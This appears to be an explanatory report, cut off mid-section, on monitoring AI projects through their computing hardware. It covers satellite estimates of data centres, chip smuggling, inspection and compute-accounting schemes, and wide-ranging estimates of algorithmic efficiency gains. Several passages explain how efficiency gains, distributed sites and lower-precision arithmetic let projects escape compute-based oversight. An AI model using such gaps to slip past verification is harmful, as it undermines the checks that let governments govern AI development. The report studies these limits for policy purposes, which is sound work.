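# Algorithmic progress and the limits of monitoring AI through computing power

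## What can an outsider learn about an AI project from its chips and buildings?

Compute-based monitoring means judging or limiting an AI project by its computing hardware or by the amount of calculation it uses. Governments and research institutes have taken it up because most of what makes an AI project succeed is hard to see from outside. Code, data and the know-how of a few hundred researchers leave almost no trace that a satellite can photograph, but chips, buildings, power lines and cooling towers do. Together, these visible parts form the project's hardware footprint. Observers usually want to know how close the project has come to some dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, and they can only infer this from the footprint, in several steps.

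### The basic terms

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run is the long calculation that adjusts those numbers until the model does its task well. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one chip about 3,200 years at full speed. A hundred thousand of them could finish it in about twelve days at full speed, or in about seven weeks at a more realistic quarter of that speed.

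Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text and other data. Post-training then draws usable abilities out of the pretrained model, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Inference means running the finished model. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but users ask for a great many answers, and developers can also use more inference compute to improve quality by letting the model reason for longer before it replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this practice as widespread across developers. All of these activities run on much the same chips, often in the same buildings, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which is under way.

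### Why governments chose to watch compute

AI development depends on data, algorithms, compute and people who can combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the input governments can most easily monitor and control, for four reasons. Compute is detectable because a leading model needs thousands of specialised chips in a large building that draws a lot of power. The servers for 20,000 H100s take more than 25 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their specifications. Finally, few firms supply it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced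 AI chips.

Algorithms are much harder to control than chips. Once a method is published, others can copy it for free. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is also hard to monitor, because citation counts are only a rough guide to who is productive and civil liberties limit how closely a state may track its researchers.

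The history of the field gave a further reason to judge AI projects by their computing power. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. The price-performance of chips doubled only every two to two and a half years, so much of the growth came from developers buying more chips. Researchers also found scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its compute, data and parameters, and in which error falls smoothly as compute rises. If bigger runs reliably produce better models, the size of a project's runs is a fair proxy for the quality of its models.

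But a scaling law holds for a given architecture and algorithm, and the curve moves when the algorithm changes. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of the approach they recommend. Their four reasons show that compute is easy to govern, but how far governing compute also governs capability depends on how steady the relationship between the two is.

### From a building to a training run

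Without help from a foreign AI project, an analyst who wants to know what it can do has to estimate first how many chips are running and where, then who is using them, how much of that use went into one model, and finally what such a model can do.

The most detailed public work on locating and counting chips comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains, analysts find a site through news reports, company announcements or freshly cleared land in satellite images. They then look for features that in combination set an AI data centre apart from a warehouse: cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling matters most, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out again as heat. Analysts count the units and the fans on them, estimate how much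 heat they can carry off, and work backwards:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of what the owner was acquiring a quarter earlier. The last step is to convert the total to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. Public information helps at every stage. Diesel generators pollute, so American builders generally need air-quality permits, which list the number and size of the generators. Grid operators announce large new loads, and some executives post their chip counts on social media.

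Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page applies the method to a site in Inner Mongolia, where workers began clearing land in October 2023. In March 2026 one new building had its cooling towers, but the analysts did not count it as running at full capacity because they saw no water vapour above the towers and a crane still stood over the roof. By May, coloured smears in the satellite pictures indicated that the fans were turning, and cars were parked in front. The analysts raised their estimate of the site's capacity from 19,000 to 41,000 H100-equivalents. In August, with another building running, the estimate reached 81,000, with 170 megawatts of power. That is about 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

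Such estimates are fairly accurate for sites that analysts have found and can see clearly. Epoch AI's own checks suggest that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. But its analysts first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The standard Amazon building is also hard to assess because it has no obvious fans when seen from above, yet it can house tens of thousands of chips. Coverage is the larger problem. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method includes little guidance on how to interpret the images, while SemiAnalysis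 sells a comparable model to companies and does not publish it.

Chip sales and customs records offer a second way to estimate the total, by country rather than by site. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes a dataset of shipments by the main chip designers, and Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smuggling makes these counts less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on indictments and investigative journalism, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the compute in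 China, and the range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is discovered. These figures also exclude chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

Outsiders who know where the chips are may still not know who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a particular building is often secret. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a national total is a poor guide to how much any one laboratory uses. A laboratory's share is even harder to estimate when it is part of a larger company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, because outsiders can only guess how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its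 cloud customers and its other products.

Then there is the share that goes into one model. A ceiling is easy to work out:

Training compute = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. On that assumption, the whole Horinger site would deliver about 0.9 to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it worked on a single model for ninety days. Few developers could devote all their computing power to one run. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Denain and Wu find that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Combining the two OpenAI figures,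 though they come from different years, suggests that perhaps a twentieth of the company's compute spending went into final training runs for the models it released.

Those shares came from company disclosures and press reports, not from observing buildings. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending because they were going public in Hong Kong, and Epoch AI took OpenAI's totals from press reports. A state project would not publish a prospectus. The shares also change over time. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but GPT-5 broke that pattern. Epoch AI observed that data centre construction continued while the growth of training runs slowed, so an analyst who estimated the size of training runs from construction would have been wrong about that period.

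### Watching without consent, and verifying with it

An outsider can do everything described so far without the rival's consent. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this unilateral verification. They judge that it can reveal the broad shape of what a state is doing, such as its investments in compute and power, but not the details of what the machines calculate. They think even espionage and hacking are unlikely to let one state reliably and continuously monitor the computations in another's data centres. Cooperative verification requires the consent of the party under scrutiny, which tries to show that it is keeping the rules of an agreement while the other side examines the evidence. Unilateral methods are still useful under such an agreement for detecting undeclared sites.

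Outsiders can learn a good deal if the project consents to inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they aren't moved. They prefer tracking chips along the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. They also describe compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have been doing and inspectors re-run some of the declared work on machines that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

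The last requirement is demanding. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year. At a quarter of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 112 million chip-hours. Inspectors can rule that run out only if the register accounts for about 87% of the site's chip-hours.

For now, outsiders are mostly limited to observing AI projects. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, though they probably could after some years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts think the checks could be built into chips in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think this is impossible.

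### Effective compute

Suppose the inspectors did get everything they asked for, and knew exactly how much compute went into a rival's newest model. They would still have to convert FLOP into capability, and the rate of exchange changes. Researchers find better architectures, cleaner data and better training recipes, so a later run gets further on the same number of FLOP. Algorithmic progress is this fall over time in the compute that a fixed capability needs. Its effect can go into one line:

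E = C × A

C is physical compute, the FLOP that the chips perform. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, when A equals 1. If base-year methods needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a certain capability and today's methods need 10²⁶, then A is 3. E is effective compute, the FLOP that base-year methods would have needed for the same result.

Suppose a project trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year. Its researchers then triple A, and it trains another model on the same chips for the same number of days. C is still 10²⁶, but E is now 3 × 10²⁶, so the new model is about as good as one that the old methods could have produced only with three times as many chips or by training three times as long. Satellite images of the site would look the same as before. If the project had bought three times as many chips instead, E would have come out the same, but an observer would have seen new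 buildings, new generators and a much larger draw on the grid. The tripling of A also makes the inspectors' job harder, even with their register. A run that matches the one they feared now takes about 37 million chip-hours, so they have to account for nearly 96% of the site's time to rule it out.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) defined effective compute by comparing the FLOP needed to train the models of 2018 with the FLOP needed to reach the same level by scaling up the models of 2012. The paper left open whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more over those years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) later built effective compute into a scaling law and fitted it to data on language models. Although A is written as one number, its value depends on the capability being measured. The 2020 paper measured a 25-fold gain in one domain, and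 argued that the gain for new capabilities might be a hundredfold or more.

Errors in estimating C and A also behave differently. An analyst whose estimate of a site's power is off by a factor of 1.4 will probably be off by about as much next year, and a new photograph or permit may shrink the error. If the analyst calibrates on last year's models and then holds A fixed, the error compounds for as long as the rival's researchers keep making progress, and the analyst can't see this in the images. Harack and colleagues plan for the worst and assume that algorithmic progress may drastically raise what a given amount of compute can do. Scher and Thiergart count such progress among the core difficulties of verification. Whether they are right to worry so much depends on how large A has become and how fast it is changing.

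## How fast do better algorithms cut the compute a given capability needs?

Researchers state the growth of algorithmic efficiency either as the factor by which the compute for a fixed capability falls in a year, or as a halving time, the number of months that compute takes to fall by half. Converting one into the other is easy:

Annual factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

A halving time of twelve months cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2 each year, and a halving time of three months cuts it by a factor of 16. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. In two years, an equally capable model would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a twelve-month halving time, which is still a large project. With a three-month halving time, it would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed could complete in under three weeks.

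Published rates span that range and extend beyond both ends. The 2020 paper that defined effective compute gave one of the earliest, finding that the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× a year. Nearly all later estimates for language models are higher, and they vary widely.

### Predicting text, 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors gathered more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result gives a model's log-perplexity, its average error in predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one), on one of two standard text collections, WikiText (from Wikipedia) or the Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper articles).

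The researchers matched the results with each model's date and training compute, then fitted scaling laws for effective compute. They attributed to algorithms whatever improvement the growth in physical compute couldn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital can't explain.

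The estimated halving time was about 8 months, or a 2.8× gain in efficiency a year. Epoch AI's summary gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year. The conference version of the paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which is much less informative because it ranges from 64× a year to under 1.5×. Developers tended to add compute and adopt better methods at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI attributes 60% to 95% of the performance gains to scaling and the remaining 5% to 40% to new algorithms. The switch to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, equalled almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

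Ho has since pointed out a weakness in this kind of model in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He writes that one of his own papers treated software quality as depending only on the date, which falsely implies that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who has written with Ho on the subject, argues that the assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

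Text prediction is also a narrow test. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from post-training, and its data end before reasoning models arrived. It probably also misses much of the benefit of better training data. Developers have learned to train on cleaner and more useful text, which makes their models better at the tasks people care about but does little to help them predict the raw web. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) suspects that Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, still beats Alibaba's much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 or modelling the patterns of internet spam.

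### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, come closer to measuring useful abilities. The trouble is that models master most of them within a few years, sometimes within months, and the scores then stop distinguishing one model from another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by joining 38 benchmarks together. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted a formula that places models and benchmarks on a single scale:

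score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the formula can compare an old model with a new one even if the two share no benchmark. It gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

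To separate algorithms from compute, Ho and Denain's team then write capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. Only three families had enough public data, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. With k in hand, they could work out b for every model whose compute they knew, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

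e^(annual rise in b ÷ k) = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

That is a halving time of about four and a half months. A developer that did not increase its training compute would still gain the same 0.297 in a year. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 a year in total, so on these figures slightly more than half of the improvement would have come without any extra training compute.

The 6× estimate is very sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. Ho, Denain and their co-authors don't know why the Llama 3.1 models gained so little from extra compute. They trust that figure less but saw no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1× to 50×.

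They also tried other methods on much the same data. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7× a year, probably an underestimate, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the calculation attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gives 20×. Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. None of these methods is unreasonable, but their central estimates differ by up to a factor of seven.

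### Catching up and going first

Catch-up progress is the reduction over time in the compute needed to match an existing model, rather than to build the best model in the world. If one developer reaches a certain score with 10²⁵ FLOP and another reaches the same score a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress over that year was 10×. Anyone with release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute can measure it.

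Progress at the frontier is the gain in capability that better methods give the leading developer's next training run. Measuring it directly would require scaling up last year's methods until they matched the new model. Nobody is likely to spend that much on outdated methods, so researchers use them to train a series of smaller models and extrapolate.

Catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the capability is achievable, and the leader may have published part of the method. The follower can also use the leader's model to write training data, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, which researchers call distillation. Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. The leader can distil its own models into smaller ones, but it has no stronger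 model to learn from. However, if extra compute yields diminishing returns at the frontier, it would take an enormous amount of compute to replace a good algorithm there, so the same improvement would count for more FLOP.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, measured catch-up progress directly. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For a score of 35, for example, he started with the earliest model in the data to score at least 35, then picked out each later model that did so with less training compute than any before it. This gave five models, released between January and September 2025. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm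 of their compute against release date, and its slope corresponds to a 26× fall in compute per year.

Scher repeated this at every fifth point on the index. Of the nine score levels that count towards his average, seven give rates between about 9× and 70× a year. The 25-point level gives 210×, and the 45-point level about 30,000×. He averaged the logarithms of the rates, using weights he chose by judgement, and got 57× a year, which the title rounds up to 60×. The median is 16×. Leaving out only the 45-point level lowers the average to about 25×.

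The 45-point level shows how such a line can go wrong. The first model to reach it was Grok 3, for which xAI used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, but it is implausible that the field's algorithms improved tenfold in that week. Ho, Denain and their co-authors noticed the same problem with GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that would be an improvement of more than 200 million times. When they drew such lines on their own data, the results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They put these results in an appendix because they considered them unreliable.

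Errors in the compute estimates also tend to make the lines steeper. The method selects the model with the least compute at each score, so an estimate that is much too low sets a new record, while one that is much too high usually has no effect. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200× because of a couple of wrong entries in the database, which he then corrected.

One critic attributed the result mainly to Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44× and a median of 16×, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, and some test questions leak into the training data, so later models may look better than they are. Scher's overall estimate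 for catch-up progress is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. His critic's forecast for the most efficient model of September 2026 implied about 13×, so the two ended up fairly close, and both thought 3× was too low for catch-up.

### Working backwards from prices

Most developers don't disclose their training compute, but they do publish what they charge. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, use prices to estimate how fast inference is becoming more efficient. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to October 2025, and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. This gives the cost of taking the whole test, which matters because reasoning models can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score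 and price. Then they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

where β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant level of performance. The price of a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year.

Better algorithms are only one reason prices fall. Chips also get cheaper, and companies cut their margins when competitors appear. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of running them. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 3× a year remained, a halving time of seven and a half months. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier study by the same group, gave estimates of 3× to 10× a year, depending on the method.

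The rate varies widely across benchmarks and performance levels. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of very difficult science questions, the price of the best performance fell 31× a year before these corrections, and the price of the weakest fell only 1.7×. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, the data covered only 19 models and were consistent with no progress.

### Does one name cover too many things?

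Three of the best-known rates are similar, but Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, that this is a coincidence because they describe different things. The 2024 study found a halving time of 8 months, and the price study found about 7.5 months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4× a year, which is a halving time of about 6 months.

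Byrnes distinguishes five kinds of improvement. The first is changes to the core learning algorithm, such as a new network design. The second is changes that let a model handle longer documents. The third is tuning software to particular chips, which has a limit because a chip can't exceed its peak speed. The fourth is better data, including distillation. The fifth is new abilities, such as reasoning at length or working with images, which he doesn't think he can express as efficiency gains. He attributes a total efficiency gain of less than 10×, or about 30% a year, to changes to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself.

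He attributes the 8-month figure to improvements, such as the Transformer, that help large runs more than small ones. If developers adopt such a method once and then only build bigger models, a calculation like the one from 2024 will keep showing algorithmic progress even though nobody has invented anything new. He thinks Amodei's figure can't hold very far back, since 4× a year compounds to 16,000× over seven years, and he suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that they spend too much time waiting for each other, and has its engineers restore utilisation to its previous level. An insider might record that work as a gain from algorithms. An outsider has already counted the new chips at normal utilisation, so multiplying the two numbers counts the same gain twice. An analyst who takes C from satellite images and A from a company's statements risks making this mistake.

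Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a fall of about 600× in seven years. He roughly splits this into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the fall is about 100×, or slightly less than 2× a year. Byrnes makes clear that the split is a guess, but the total comes from comparing two working models.

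Experiments give some support to his low figure for the core algorithm. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues start from an estimate, derived from the 2024 study, that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without important innovations of the period and could account for less than 10× of this. They estimate that innovations they did not test add less than another 10×. Much of the remaining gap comes from improvements that depend on scale. By Ho's reading, their results imply progress of 2.23× a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, but this is a long extrapolation, because the largest experiments behind the figure used about 10¹⁸ FLOP. In a follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach puts progress at about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay the same.

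Ho accepts much of the criticism. He points out that GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and that at 10× a year they would differ in efficiency by a factor of a million, which the differences in their design can't explain. He thinks better data and scale account for most of the gain. But he still guesses that the training compute for a fixed capability falls about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, because he includes data and post-training in the total. He also makes an estimate that depends less on fitted trends. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He uses the way scores rose with compute among OpenAI's other models to estimate a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

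Some readers of Byrnes's essay objected that post-training should count as an efficiency gain, since a small model with good post-training can match a much larger one without it. Byrnes raised his figure for the core algorithm from 3–5× to 10× after comments on the first version. He acknowledges that he has never trained a language model.

The choice of label matters less to someone monitoring a rival's data centers, because cleaner data raises A just as a better network design does and is just as hard to see. Byrnes's categories are useful for extrapolation. Tuning for a particular chip eventually stops yielding gains, and distillation works only while there is a stronger model to imitate, so a rate that depends on them may not last, even if it was measured accurately.

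### The estimates side by side

Where a source gives only an annual factor, the halving time in the table follows from the formula at the start of the section.

| Estimate | What falls, or improves | Rate per year | Halving time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining compute for a fixed log-perplexity, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 5–14 months (95%); about 2–22 months (90%) in the conference version |
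| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Training compute for a fixed capability score | 6× | 4.6 months | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | The same | 9× | 3.8 months | 3–40× |
| MIRI, weighted mean | Training compute to match an existing model | 57× | 2 months | Scher's overall guess is 20×, 2–200× (80%) |
| MIRI, median | The same | 16× | 2.9 months | As above |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Inference cost of a fixed score, without hardware and competition | 3× | 7.6 months | 1.7–31× between weakest and strongest models, before corrections |
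| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training compute for a fixed capability | 10× | 3.6 months | 2–50× (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | Pretraining compute, extrapolated to runs of 10²³ FLOP | 2.2× | 10 months | None given |
| Gundlach, follow-up | Training compute at fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 18 months | None given |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the Transformer | 1.3× | about 32 months | None given |

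Several papers since mid-2026 choose among these rates instead of measuring new ones, and their conclusions depend on which rate they choose. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes 3× a year as a conservative figure and multiplies it by the growth in chip performance per dollar and in spending, which gives about 11× a year for effective compute. With the 6× it also cites, the result would be over 22×. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments might lose their ability to restrain AI, quotes a range from 3× to 60×.

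The most recent paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), simulates whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no additional hardware. It takes its rates of efficiency progress from the literature, where estimates differ by an order of magnitude. In the simulations, the acceleration never happens when efficiency progress is in its slowest fifth, and it happens 85% of the time when progress is in its fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

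### Which rate applies to which project

The rate an analyst should use for a particular rival depends on whether that rival is leading or following. For a follower, the catch-up figures apply, and roughly 10× to 20× a year seems a fair reading of them when extreme values are given less weight. The leading project can't copy anyone, so a rate nearer 3× to 6× is probably safer. The evidence for that range is thin, because the 3× comes from pretraining up to 2023 and the 6× depends on twelve Llama models.

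How large algorithmic progress looks also depends on whether the analyst holds capability or compute constant. In the benchmark study, a 6× yearly fall in the FLOP needed for a fixed score is equivalent to a yearly rise of 0.3 in capability on the same FLOP, less than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The 6× figure is the one needed by someone worried that a dangerous model will become cheap enough for a small group to train, while the 0.3 figure is more useful to someone monitoring a site whose computing power hasn't changed. Converting between the two requires k, which researchers know poorly, so analysts who agree about how much better the models have become can still disagree about how much compute that improvement saved.

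A newer model can take less compute to train but cost more to run. Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run on the benchmarks, because its price per token was similar and it used many more tokens to reason through its answers. An observer counting only training FLOP would record a tenfold gain in efficiency, although some of the work had moved to inference. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risks, since a single dangerous task usually costs little compared with what a serious attacker can spend. His critic replied that running costs are large enough to matter for the hardest tasks that models can now do.

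All the training estimates depend on knowing how much compute went into each model, and outsiders often have no good figure for the leading companies' closed models. Scher's main data leave out OpenAI's o1 for this reason. o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have used less compute, in which case the line for that level would have started lower and been less steep. Missing models can also make the estimates too low. If a closed model reached some score months before the first one in the data, the record begins too late and leaves out the progress in between. Scher's critic would usually expect this second effect to be larger, so that the true rate of catch-up is higher than the estimates suggest, but nobody can check this without the companies' own figures.

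## Which improvements can a project make without adding chips?

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress combines many separate improvements. Some are invisible to outsiders, while others show up, if at all, as chips moved from one job to another. Small projects can use only some of them. Researchers compare improvements by compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute a new method needs. A gain of 2× halves the FLOP needed for the same result, so it doubles A.

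### Savings inside the training run

An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses nearly all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of its network into sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. It can therefore hold far more parameters than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token.

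Estimates of the saving vary. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 7× to 11×, though the upper end is just the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Gundlach and colleagues use 2×, because comparisons at equal FLOP tend to come out lower. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one study that found 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. In both studies, the saving grows with the size of the run.

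Other changes to the architecture improve the efficiency of attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each token to the others. The computation this step needs grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 10,000 tokens has up to 100 million pairs to process. Sparse attention relates each token only to a chosen subset of about 100, the square root of the total, which leaves about a million pairs. Multi-query attention makes the parallel parts of the attention step share some of their stored data. It barely reduces the computation needed for training, but in the original test it made generating text about 12 times faster.

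FlashAttention does the same arithmetic in a different order so that chips spend less time fetching data from slow memory. Sanderson's team cite speedups of 2× to 4× over a standard implementation. This raises chip utilisation, so it belongs to C, not A. An analyst who still assumes last year's utilisation will underestimate the compute in a rival's training run.

Lower-precision arithmetic can also lead an analyst to underestimate the computation in a training run. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 8-bit training among DeepSeek-V3's main innovations, where most developers had used 16 bits. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and shorter numbers take up less memory. The run still needs the same number of operations, so an analyst who multiplies the number of chips by their 16-bit speed could miss up to half of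 them.

A developer can also save compute by dividing a budget better between the size of the model and the amount of text. For a dense model,

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

so the same budget can pay for a large model that reads little or a small one that reads a lot. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that model and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules. With 10²² FLOP, the older rule trains a model of about 41 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, and the newer one trains about 5 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens. At the compute typical of 2023, the newer rule reached the same error with 3.7× less.

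A project can make that gain only once. Developers now go beyond the rule, training even smaller models on even more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models are shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla size.

Better training data also saves compute. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained models using combinations of open model recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12× gain and better recipes gave 3.7×. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection drew on the whole web and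 trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

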